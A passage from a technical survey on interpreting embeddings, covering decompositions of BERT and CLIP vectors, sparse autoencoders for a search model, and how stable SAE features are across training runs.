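The feed-forward term contains most of the information needed to predict the hidden word, but BERT's output layer reaches only 1.4% accuracy when given that term alone. Adding the constants raises accuracy to 48.8%, and removing them from the complete vector lowers it from 57.3% to 32.5%. The output layer therefore depends heavily on the constants, which Mickus and colleagues did not expect to be meaningful. For word senses, the attention term alone does slightly better than the complete vector.

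The decomposition identifies which type of block contributed to an embedding, but not what it contributed. Feed-forward blocks are the main obstacle, since a linear map from their inputs to their outputs leaves 30–60% of the variance unexplained. The attention term also includes feed-forward effects, because attention in later layers mixes vectors that already contain feed-forward outputs.

Many transformers since BERT normalise only the copy of the vector that goes into a block, so each block changes the running sum from h to h + block(LN(h)), where LN is layer normalisation. The residual stream is therefore an exact sum of block outputs, with no rescaling until the end.

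### Position and topic as averages

Another way to obtain an exact sum is to average. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, feed many texts of equal length to a model and write the vector at position t of text c as

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t).

The first term, μ, is the mean of all the vectors. The position part, pos(t), is the average over all texts at position t, minus μ. The context part, ctx(c), is the average over all positions in text c, minus μ. The remainder is what is left, so the equation holds for any data, even noise. Statisticians call this calculation two-way analysis of variance.

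With two texts, two positions and a single coordinate, the vectors might be:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1 | 3 |
| Text B | 5 | 9 |

The mean is 4.5, the position parts are −1.5 and 1.5, and the context parts are −2.5 and 2.5. The remainders are 0.5 or −0.5. For the first position of text B, the sum is 4.5 − 1.5 + 2.5 − 0.5 = 5. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 35, of which position contributes 9, context 25 and the remainder 1. These contributions add up to the total only because both texts have the same number of positions.

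Song and Zhong analysed 6,400 text samples per model. The table gives averages over all layers for texts from the web.

| Model | Relative strength of position | Cosine between position and context parts | Cosine between context parts, same cluster | Different clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| BLOOM | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
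| Llama 2 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

The position parts lie close to a space of about 9 to 13 dimensions, where they form a smooth, often spiral curve. The context parts form clusters that match documents or topics. In GPT-2 and BERT, the position and context parts are nearly at right angles to each other, so a later layer could use one without much interference from the other.

The relative strength in the table is the largest singular value of the position parts divided by the largest singular value of all the centred vectors. It is not a share of variance, because if position were the strongest single direction, the ratio would be 1 however much variance the other directions had.

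The ratio is much lower for BLOOM and Llama 2, probably because they build position into the attention calculation, whereas GPT-2 and BERT add a position vector to the input. On Wikipedia text, Llama 2's ratio was 0.07, and the cosine between its position and context parts rose to 0.32. The clean separation in GPT-2 therefore does not hold for all transformers.

The position parts hardly depend on what the text is about. BLOOM produced similar ones even for sequences of random tokens. Song and Zhong also multiplied GPT-2's position parts by the model's attention weights. In more than 43% of attention heads, the resulting scores peaked at the token's own position for over 80% of positions, which would make those heads favour nearby tokens. This calculation is more direct evidence of how the model uses the position parts than the shape of the curve is.

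Averaging over texts and positions leaves in the remainder everything specific to a single token, including which word it is. An auditor cannot use either this method or the sum over blocks to learn that a vector represents, say, a dog on a beach.

### SpLiCE: writing an image as a list of words

CLIP puts pictures and text in the same space, which gives a simple way to name what a picture's vector encodes. If the vector for a photograph is close to a weighted sum of the vectors for "dog", "beach" and "sunset", those words describe it. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a procedure that requires no training in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*.

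They first ask when such a sum should exist. Suppose every image and every text contains certain amounts ω₁, ω₂, … of a long list of concepts. They make four assumptions:

- Only a few of the amounts are above zero.
- CLIP ignores everything else, such as camera angle or the choice between synonyms.
- CLIP's vector is a linear function of the amounts.
- An image and a text with the same amounts have the same vector.

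The third assumption makes the image vector a sum of ωⱼ times the vector for a picture of concept j alone. By the fourth, that vector equals the text vector cⱼ of the matching word, so

image vector = ω₁c₁ + ω₂c₂ + ….

Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that the assumptions hold exactly. To test linearity, they placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and compared CLIP's vector for the combined image with its vectors for the two originals. The best weights were close to ½ each (0.48 and 0.45 for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs), as expected of an average. But the weighted sum had a cosine of 0.76 with the combined image's vector, which left about 42% of that vector's squared length unexplained by the two originals (1 − 0.76² ≈ 0.42). For two joined captions, the cosine was 0.88.

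The fourth assumption fails for raw CLIP vectors. The average cosine is about 0.3 between two unrelated images or two unrelated captions, and about 0 between images and captions. Images occupy one narrow cone and texts another, and positive sums of vectors from the text cone cannot reach the image cone. SpLiCE corrects for this by subtracting the mean image vector from images and the mean word vector from words, then rescaling everything to length one. All three average cosines are then about 0. To recover an ordinary CLIP vector, SpLiCE adds the image mean back and rescales.

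The vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400m, a huge collection of images from the web. The team left out near-duplicates, meaning concepts whose vectors have a cosine above 0.9. Let C be the matrix with these vectors as columns and z the corrected image vector. Ideally one would look for the shortest list of words whose sum has almost the same direction as z. That search is too slow, so SpLiCE penalises the sum of the weights instead of counting them:

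minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σⱼ wⱼ, with every wⱼ ≥ 0.

This resembles the loss of an SAE, except that the dictionary is fixed and a solver finds the weights separately for each image. With λ around 0.2 to 0.3, most images get 5 to 20 words. The team rules out negative weights because they are hard to interpret. "Minus tiger" has no obvious meaning, and even the vectors of opposites such as "day" and "night" do not point in opposite directions.

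At the solution, cⱼ · (z − Cw) equals λ for every word with a nonzero weight and is at most λ for every other word. Suppose an image has an inner product of 0.6 with "dog" and 0.5 with "puppy", the two words have a cosine of 0.8, and λ is 0.2. Giving "dog" a weight of 0.4 satisfies its condition, since 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. That leaves 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.18 for "puppy", which is below 0.2, so "puppy" gets no weight. Its absence therefore doesn't show that CLIP failed to represent a puppy, because "dog" already accounts for most of the image's similarity to "puppy".

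### How much of CLIP the words capture

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether the reconstructed vectors still work for zero-shot classification, in which CLIP assigns an image to the class whose name has the closest vector. With 20 to 35 words per image, accuracy fell from 90% to 86% on Caltech101, from 67% to 66% on SUN397 and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007. The reconstructions were poor, and their cosine similarity to the original vectors was often no higher than that of reconstructions built from a dictionary of random vectors.

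The team concludes that CLIP vectors contain a lot of "non-semantic" information that words should not capture. But some of what the words miss is clearly semantic. Many ImageNet classes, such as "red-breasted merganser", are hard to describe in one or two words, and adding the class names to the vocabulary improved accuracy considerably.

SpLiCE did much worse in a later test on a different version of CLIP. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) ran SpLiCE with default settings on a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. On 100 ImageNet classes, their combined accuracy measure was 69.3% for CLIP and 38.9% for SpLiCE. On a collection of bird species, it was 47.4% for CLIP and 7.0% for SpLiCE. A list of words may therefore preserve broad categories in one model and lose fine distinctions in another.

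Even so, such lists are useful for finding oddities in a dataset. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled pictures, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while "uniform" and "tuxedo" were among the clothing concepts for "man". Bhalla and colleagues checked the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 in the class "woman" showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. In ImageNet's class "kimono", the seventh most common concept was "doll", but every picture showed a real person, so the word must come from CLIP or the captions it was trained on.

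The team also tried removing a concept by setting the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. Zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%. This edit was made to SpLiCE's reconstruction, so we can't tell from it how much of the information about glasses is in the part of CLIP's vector that the words never captured.

In a user study with 20 images, participants rated the word lists more relevant to the image and more informative than explanations from two other methods. These ratings measure how well the words fit the picture, which a person can judge without knowing anything about CLIP.

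### Rotating the SVD

SVD has the opposite strengths, reconstructing vectors well but often giving directions that mix unrelated themes. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, keep the SVD's space and look for better axes within it. They first rescale the table of image vectors, then compute A ≈ UDVᵀ with k directions and choose a rotation R:

Z = UDR, Y = VR.

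The columns of Y are the new concept directions, and Z holds each image's weights. The product ZYᵀ is the same for every R, so rotating does not change the reconstruction. The team chooses R with Varimax, a criterion from the 1950s that maximises the variance of the squared weights. This favours weights that are either large or close to zero, so each image depends mainly on a few concepts.

Varimax returns axes for any data, so the team first tests whether the data has preferred directions. They randomly rotate each image's row of U, independently of the other rows. This preserves the length of every row but destroys any direction that many images share. They then compare the real data with many of these randomized copies on how far the distribution along each axis departs from a Gaussian and on the highest Varimax score that any rotation achieves.

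ImageNet photographs scored far above their scrambled copies. The two statistics gave p-values of 0.62 and 0.81 for images of pure noise, and 0.55 and 0.60 for random vectors that had never passed through CLIP, so the test correctly gave no positive result for either. A positive result for a set of vectors shows that some directions are special, but it does not establish that all 50 concepts an analyst extracts are real. Zhao and colleagues also note that the test does not handle structured noise.

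Varimax provably finds the true directions, up to order and sign, if the concepts vary independently and each has a kurtosis above 3, the value for a Gaussian. A concept that is absent from most images and strong in a few meets the kurtosis condition, but a factor that splits the data evenly does not. For example, if two independent factors a and b are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, each has a kurtosis of 1. Varimax would then return a + b and a − b, because each of these is zero half the time. The sparsity penalty in an SAE can also produce combinations instead of the factors themselves.

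To label a concept, the program compares its direction with the CLIP vectors of many short descriptions and keeps the closest. For one concept, which the team picked by hand as an illustration, all four descriptions mention butterflies feeding. For another, picked at random from 50, the descriptions mention drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a screwdriver set. The team labels it "screws", but "long thin objects" would fit the descriptions at least as well.

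At similar numbers of concepts, the rotated SVD reconstructs CLIP vectors much better than SpLiCE. However, the counts are not quite comparable, because SpLiCE picks a few words per image from 15,000, while the rotated SVD uses one short list of concepts for all images and gives each image a weight on every entry.

Zhao and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the error of any fixed vocabulary that cannot reproduce the true concept directions. This limit probably does not explain SpLiCE's losses, because a vocabulary of 15,000 varied vectors almost certainly spans all 512 dimensions. With unrestricted weights, it could reproduce any direction, and the limit would be zero. SpLiCE's restriction to a few positive weights is the more likely cause. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed 512 words per image, its ImageNet accuracy matched CLIP's.

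The rotated directions affect classification. In the Waterbirds dataset, the background usually matches the bird, so a classifier may rely on water or forest instead of the animal. Removing the background concepts raised zero-shot accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 38.1% to 60.7%. Reconstructing the vectors from all 50 concepts gave 39.0%, so the gain came from the removal, not the compression. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the gain was less than one percentage point.

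Ozdemir and colleagues replaced the solver with a single learned matrix A. Its columns start out as the text vectors of several thousand concepts, and training then changes them so that scores in the concept space match CLIP's. The score of an image v for a class t is

(vA) · (tA) = Σⱼ (vA)ⱼ(tA)ⱼ,

so it splits exactly into one contribution per concept. On the 100 ImageNet classes this method scored 68.2%, close to CLIP's 69.3%.

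The concept names can be wrong even when the scores agree well with CLIP, because rotating the concept space changes the contributions but leaves every score the same. Only a second loss term, which keeps the columns close to the original text vectors, ties the columns to their names. When the team gave agreement with CLIP 100 times as much weight, accuracy rose slightly, but the explanations began to include concepts unrelated to the image. When they gave it a hundredth of the weight, accuracy on the unseen classes fell from 85% to 51%.

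### Training a dictionary for a search engine

Most text embeddings have no second kind of data that could supply names, so Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, learned a dictionary from the vectors themselves and had a language model name its entries. They studied SimLM, a text embedding model for search with 768-dimensional vectors.

The training data were SimLM's vectors for 8.8 million passages and 0.5 million queries from MS MARCO, a standard collection of web searches. The SAE had 24,576 directions, 32 times the number of dimensions in the vectors. It kept only the largest entries in each batch, an average of k per text, so a complicated passage could use more directions than a simple one. An additional loss term discouraged directions that never became active.

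The table compares four values of k. Reciprocal rank is 1 if the right passage comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on; it is 0 if the passage is not among the first ten. In the intruder test, GPT-4.1 mini was given the nine passages that activate a direction most strongly and a random passage that does not activate it, and had to pick out the random one. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

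| Vectors | Unexplained variance | Mean reciprocal rank | Right passages in the first 1,000 | Intruder identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimLM | – | 0.411 | 98.6% | – |
| SAE, k = 32 | 19.0% | 0.328 | 96.4% | 85.9% |
| SAE, k = 48 | 16.4% | 0.338 | 96.8% | 82.9% |
| SAE, k = 64 | 14.6% | 0.347 | 97.3% | 80.8% |
| SAE, k = 128 | 10.7% | 0.371 | 98.0% | 76.4% |

Even the most accurate SAE loses a tenth of SimLM's reciprocal rank, although nearly all the right passages remain in the first 1,000. The order at the top depends on small differences between vectors, which an approximation loses first. The directions also become harder to interpret as the reconstruction improves. For their labels, Park and colleagues chose the SAE with k = 32, which has the directions that are easiest to interpret but the least accurate reconstruction.

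### How the labels arise, and what they describe

For each direction, a language model read the passages that activated it most and summarised what they had in common. One passage about prices and incomes in the 1960s strongly activated "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" and, less strongly, "1960s-70s cultural and fashion evolution" and "Economic inflation definition and causes". Directions that are active in very many passages tend to be vague. The team therefore multiplied each activation by

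idf(i) = log[|D| / (1 + nᵢ)],

where |D| is the number of passages and nᵢ the number that activate direction i. This puts the specific concepts at the top of the list. SimLM's own score does not include this factor, so the list may understate the common directions that influence the ranking.

Park and colleagues checked the labels with human readers. People saw the labels and activation strengths for one passage and picked it out from ten candidates in 94.3% of 600 trials. The other nine passages were random, so knowing the general topic was usually enough. In a harder test, people saw the labels and strengths for a query and two passages, and said which passage SimLM had ranked higher. They were right 90–94% of the time, depending on the type of pair. This test concerns the model's behaviour as well as the content of the text, but a person could do well even with wrong labels by checking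 which passage shares more strong entries with the query.

A readable label describes the inputs that activate a direction but does not show that the encoder uses that direction. The intruder test examines only the nine strongest passages, while most activations are weaker and may have a different cause. If an encoder places similar passages close together, many arbitrary directions will have similar passages at their far end, so random baselines matter. A new training run may also produce a different dictionary with equally readable labels.

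In a search engine, part of the question of use has an exact answer, because the model compares texts only through inner products. If the SAE gives the query the weights zᵢ and the passage the weights yⱼ, their reconstructed score is, apart from a constant vector in the decoder,

Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢyⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ).

This formula gives the contribution of any direction to the score, and of any pair of different directions. If the query activates "dog" with weight 2, the passage activates "puppy" with weight 3, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.8, the pair adds 4.8 to the score. A list of the labels the texts share would omit this contribution. The formula covers only the final comparison, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether the encoder relied on "dog" while computing the vector.

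### Searching by concept

Park and colleagues also built a new search engine that treats directions as if they were words. It applies BM25, the keyword formula, to activations instead of word counts:

score = Σᵢ f(zᵢ) · f′(yᵢ) · idf(i), summed over the directions that both texts activate.

The function f(z) = (1 + k₂)z/(z + k₂) limits the effect of very strong activations. With k₂ = 1, an activation of 1 counts as 1, an activation of 3 counts as 1.5, and no activation counts as more than 2. The function f′, applied to the passage, also reduces the scores of passages with a large total activation, as BM25 does with long documents.

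With about 65 concepts per passage, this system reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.368, compared with 0.183 for ordinary BM25 and 0.411 for SimLM. A version with 23 concepts per passage reached 0.343 and needed less storage than the BM25 index. SPLADE-max, a neural method that assigns weights to words, reached about the same score (0.340), but it scored higher than both versions on a separate set of questions from 2020.

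The result shows that the activations retain most of the information a search needs. It is not evidence that SimLM ranks passages this way, because the new engine has its own scoring rule and ignores all pairs of different concepts. *Latent Terms* (2026) claims more broadly that vocabularies suitable for BM25 are trivial to extract from dense retrieval models.

### From tokens to whole texts

An SAE can also work on individual tokens, which is the usual practice in research on language models. The auditor must then combine the results for all the tokens in a text. Many text encoders average their token vectors, and averages preserve sums. If token t is a combination of directions dₖ with weights zₜₖ, the vector of the whole text is

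s = Σₖ z̄ₖdₖ,

where z̄ₖ is the average of zₜₖ over the tokens. Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, use this to trace a sentence vector back to its tokens. They rank directions by z̄ₖ(dₖ · s), scaled to add up to 1, which is the same kind of share that Mickus and colleagues calculated for the blocks of BERT. Averaging does lose something, because a direction that is weakly active throughout a sentence can end up with the same z̄ₖ as one that is strongly active at a single word.

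The team tested three encoders on more than 140,000 tokens of American English. A linear probe recovered the part of speech with up to 89% accuracy and a non-linear one with up to 94%. In a dictionary of 64 directions, one direction responded mainly to adjectives and another to numerals. Training rewarded the dictionary for predicting parts of speech, so these directions show that such a decomposition is possible, but not that it is the natural one.

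In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) build an embedding to describe texts. Llama 3.3 70B processes each text, and an existing SAE converts the states of the model's 50th layer into activations. They then take the maximum of each activation over the tokens instead of the average, which produces a new embedding with 65,536 coordinates rather than a decomposition of any encoder's vector. Most coordinates have a label, which a language model writes by comparing ten phrases that activate the direction with ten that do not.

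To compare two collections, the program counts how many texts in each activate a given direction and lists the directions with the largest differences. Jiang and colleagues first tried this on collections with known differences, such as film descriptions of different genres. GPT-5 compared the top five labels with the true difference, awarding 1 for a match and ½ for a related label. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for differences in tone. Some labels were indirect, such as "Q/A transition points in educational content", one of the top labels for texts written in an "organized" tone.

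The existing labels were not reliable enough for real data, so a language model relabelled the 200 directions with the largest differences and summarised them as hypotheses. A second model then checked each hypothesis against every text. In answers to 1,000 chat prompts, Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other models. On average, the method found larger differences than a language model asked to compare the texts directly, and it cost between an eighth and half as much.

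The same activations can reveal which properties occur together. For this the team uses PMI again, now between directions instead of words, and divides it by its largest possible value:

NPMI(i, j) = PMI(i, j) / (−log P(i, j)).

This measure equals 1 for two directions that are only ever active together. The method keeps only pairs whose labels have dissimilar meanings, which excludes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". In one test, ten unusual texts, including Croatian texts full of emojis, were hidden among 990 ordinary ones, and the method found the planted combinations. A language model that read the same texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

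In these comparisons the labels only have to describe the texts correctly, which anyone can check by reading the texts. The team also searched the training data of Tulu 3, an open language model, for unexpected combinations. They found that maths problems in a particular format went together with the phrase "I hope it is correct", and that Tulu 3 had learned to produce the phrase when given a problem in that format.

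## Whether the same decomposition comes out twice

If two analyses of the same model give different directions with equally good labels, neither set can count as the only correct list of what the embeddings encode. The directions can differ because training doesn't fully determine the embeddings, or because several decompositions fit the same embeddings equally well.

### Rescaling that leaves every prediction unchanged

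Suppose a recommender scores a user and a film by the inner product of their vectors, and two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their cosine is 0, so the films seem unrelated. Now double the first coordinate of every film and halve the first coordinate of every user. No score changes, because (a₁/2)(2b₁) = a₁b₁. But the films are now (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their cosine is

(4 − 1)/(√5 · √5) = 0.6.

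Doubling the second coordinate instead gives −0.6. In general, multiplying the first coordinate by s gives a cosine of (s² − 1)/(s² + 1), which can be anything between −1 and 1.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out which training objectives leave this freedom. Their model approximates a table X of users and items by XABᵀ. The rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B the item vectors. They compared two common penalties on large weights:

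‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²,
‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²).

The objective that penalizes the product ABᵀ does not fix the scale of each dimension, because replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible diagonal matrix D. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. Each item is then similar only to itself, even though the model's recommendations are unchanged.

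Separate penalties on users and items remove the freedom. Let p and q be the columns of the user and item tables for one coordinate. Rescaling by s changes their part of the penalty to

λ(s²‖p‖² + ‖q‖²/s²),

which is lowest when the two terms are equal. The solution is the even split of the SVD that Levy and Goldberg found to work well for word vectors, except that each singular value σ shrinks to σ − λ, or to zero if σ is below λ. Only rotations remain, and they do not affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether this unique scaling is also the one that best reflects meaning.

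Steck and colleagues note that the penalty on the product is equivalent to dropout on the inputs, and that it often predicts new data better than separate penalties do. A model that makes better recommendations can therefore have less meaningful cosine similarities. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, three rescalings of the same trained model gave very different item similarities. They prove their results only for linear models, but expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties.

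### Training on unit-length vectors

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the training objective is at fault, not the cosine. If training allows only item vectors of length one, the optimiser cannot rescale a coordinate, because that would change their lengths. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, since the films (2, 1) and (2, −1) still have a cosine of 0.6 when shortened to length one. The reply applies to CLIP and many other contrastive models, which normalise during training.

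The argument needs one more condition, as the two films show. Their vectors, scaled to length one, are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.2 and the second by 0.748 leaves both squared lengths at (1.44 + 0.56)/2 = 1, so the constraint still holds, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.44. Bouhsine overlooks such cases in the proof by treating a sum of zero as if every term had to be zero.

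A third film at (1, 0) removes the remaining ambiguity, because its length fixes the scale of the first coordinate and the other films then fix the second. In d dimensions, d(d + 1)/2 items in general position rule out every linear change except rotations. For 512 dimensions that is 131,328 items, which a large training set easily exceeds.

The remaining rotations matter to an auditor who wants to name directions, because the decomposition then has to determine the axes. SVD gives unique axes, apart from sign, as long as the singular values differ, but SAEs don't guarantee unique directions.

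### The same data with a different seed

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same directions and weights, apart from order and sign. According to Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, two runs converge in this way only if they have the same objective and enough data, training gets close to the lowest possible loss, and only one dictionary attains that loss.

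The last condition is difficult to meet. Classical theory guarantees it when the directions overlap little, but Barez and colleagues think strong overlap is probably unavoidable in language models. Overlap can make a decomposition ambiguous. For example, if a dictionary contains two perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂ and also (d₁ + d₂)/√2, then the vector d₁ + d₂ can be described sparsely using either the first two directions or only the third.

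Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how closely separate training runs agree. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 directions, on the output of a feed-forward block in Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both runs processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

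The order of the directions is arbitrary, so comparing the two runs requires pairing their directions. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose ran it once on the decoder's directions and once on the encoder's weights. They counted a direction as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this standard, the two runs shared 42% of their directions. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 directions, the figure was 30%.

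Comparing more runs does not quickly eliminate the unmatched directions. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the directions in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these had good labels. One direction responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of whether the label predicts which texts activate the direction. Its partner in the other run was nearly perpendicular to it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the vectors but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

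### Which directions recur

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 directions each on a middle layer of GPT-2. For each direction in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a direction recurred in about 75% of runs. About 52% of directions were stable, which they defined as recurring in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Agreement among the same 96 SAEs is therefore about 75% if a direction has to recur in one other run chosen at random, but about 52% if it has to recur in nearly all of them.

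The share also depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. The basic design uses ReLU with a penalty, TopK keeps the k largest entries, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each direction.

| SAE | Active directions | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
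| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The last two SAEs explain the same share of variance, but TopK has three times as many unstable directions, so part of the seed dependence must come from the method rather than from GPT-2's vectors. Longer training reduces instability only up to a point; in the main TopK setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

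Unstable directions matter less for reconstruction than stable ones. Setting them to zero reduced explained variance less than zeroing a quarter as many stable directions. Unstable directions are also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their labels more often describe surface features of the text, and the word "substring" occurs in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the labels of stable directions.

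Gerasimov and colleagues also compared the subspaces that these directions span. The leading dimensions of one run's unstable set captured the unstable sets of other runs almost as well as those sets' own leading dimensions did. The unstable directions from different runs may lie in the same subspace but along different axes, much as PCA can return any pair of perpendicular axes for the circle of seasons. That subspace is large. By a measure of effective dimension, the unstable directions fill 59–65% of the space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Knowing the subspace does not give an auditor individual features to name. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that a different choice of axes may not explain every unstable direction.

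Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked within single runs for signs that a direction is stable. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 directions on Pythia-70m, using three seeds for each k, and counted a direction as stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens, 64% of directions were stable for k = 64, 56% for k = 128 and only 3% for k = 256. Setting k = 256 is not very sparse, since it allows half as many active directions as Pythia-70m's vectors have dimensions (512). Most directions in these SAEs were also almost never active.

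The best single predictor of stability was crowding, the average cosine between a direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In a pair of one stable and one unstable direction, crowding ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time. The figure was only 61% for how often a direction was active, and 87% for six statistics combined.

Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, that every run would have to find an isolated direction. The result also fits poorly with the theory that overlapping directions make a dictionary ambiguous. Stable directions and their matches were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, whereas the second-best matches had a median correlation of at most 0.03. This suggests that crowded directions don't have matches just because many candidates lie nearby.

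### Less data, and one more adjective

The amount of training data also affects which directions an SAE finds. Ghosh and colleagues used Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion to compare SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Training tokens | Shared, ReLU | Shared, BatchTopK | Same partner, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
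| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% | 66.6% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% | 80.2% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% | 83.5% |

The last column drops the 0.7 threshold and only requires the encoder and decoder pairings to agree. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so good reconstruction does not show that the directions are stable. It is unclear how high the shared percentages could go, because two runs on 500 million tokens with different seeds would probably not share all their directions either.

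The high figures in the last column may be partly due to shared starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the direction has the same index number in both dictionaries. This would almost never happen by chance and suggests that the runs began from the same random weights. In one of these pairs, the direction responds to the word "average" after 5 million tokens and to mathematical formatting after 500 million.

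Even a single SAE can activate different directions for nearly identical inputs. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the directions active at a noun such as "shovel" with those active at the same noun after an adjective, as in "yellow shovel". If each direction stood for one property, the adjective should add some directions and leave the old ones active, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Across 200 series of such phrases, with up to five adjectives before the noun, the set of active directions changed much more than the meaning did.

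This may not be the SAE's fault, because the language model may represent the noun differently after an adjective. Bolik and colleagues also point out that a TopK SAE cannot pass the test, since every new active direction displaces an old one. As with "puppy" in SpLiCE, a missing direction does not show that the property is absent.

### The case for atomic features

The evidence so far suggests that an SAE's directions depend partly on chance in training. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that there may still be one correct dictionary, which they call atomic, and that larger SAEs find more of it. Their uniqueness theorem has three conditions.

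- Every embedding is exactly a sum of at most K out of M directions, f(x) = Az(x), with non-negative weights z(x).
- Any 2K of the directions are clearly independent. Formally, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every v with at most 2K nonzero entries.
- Every set of K features occurs together in some inputs, with strengths so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all.

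The second condition ensures that no embedding has two descriptions in the same dictionary. If Az = Az′ and both z and z′ have at most K nonzero entries, then z − z′ has at most 2K, so it must be zero.

The theorem covers any other dictionary that describes every embedding exactly and has the same kind of independence as A. If such a dictionary has the same size and sparsity as A, it must be identical to A apart from the order of its directions. No such dictionary can use fewer than K directions per input, and one with fewer than M directions in total must use at least 2K for some input.

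The proof is short for a rival decomposition of equal size and sparsity. With K = 2, the inputs that combine "cat" and "dog" fill a plane, which the rival must cover using pairs of its own directions. Each pair spans a plane that either coincides with this one or meets it in at most a line. A finite number of lines cannot cover a plane, so one pair must span the same plane. The same holds for "cat" and "fish". These two planes meet in a single line, the direction for "cat", so the rival must contain that direction too.

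The worked example with embeddings (3a, b) shows why the strengths have to vary. A dictionary of four combinations beat the dictionary of factors there because the strengths of a and b never changed, so only four different vectors existed. If the strengths varied freely, four directions used one at a time could not reproduce all the vectors. The example also breaks the independence condition, because the directions for a = 1 and a = −1 are opposites.

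Real text cannot literally satisfy the third condition. A text about John Coltrane is also about jazz, so no input has the narrower feature without the broader one. Peng and colleagues do not claim to have proved that atomic features exist, and they say one could even take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the assumptions.

### The recovery principle

Nobody knows M, and real SAEs are probably much too small. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a result for dictionaries with m < M directions that fit the data only approximately. Let pᵢ be the probability that atomic feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all but the m most common features. If the dictionary's loss is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, it contains a close match for every feature with

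pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C does not depend on m or M. Common features come first, and a larger dictionary has a smaller T(m), so the guarantee covers more of them. The theorem assumes that the SAE allows exactly the right number K of active directions, and that each feature often occurs without any given other one.

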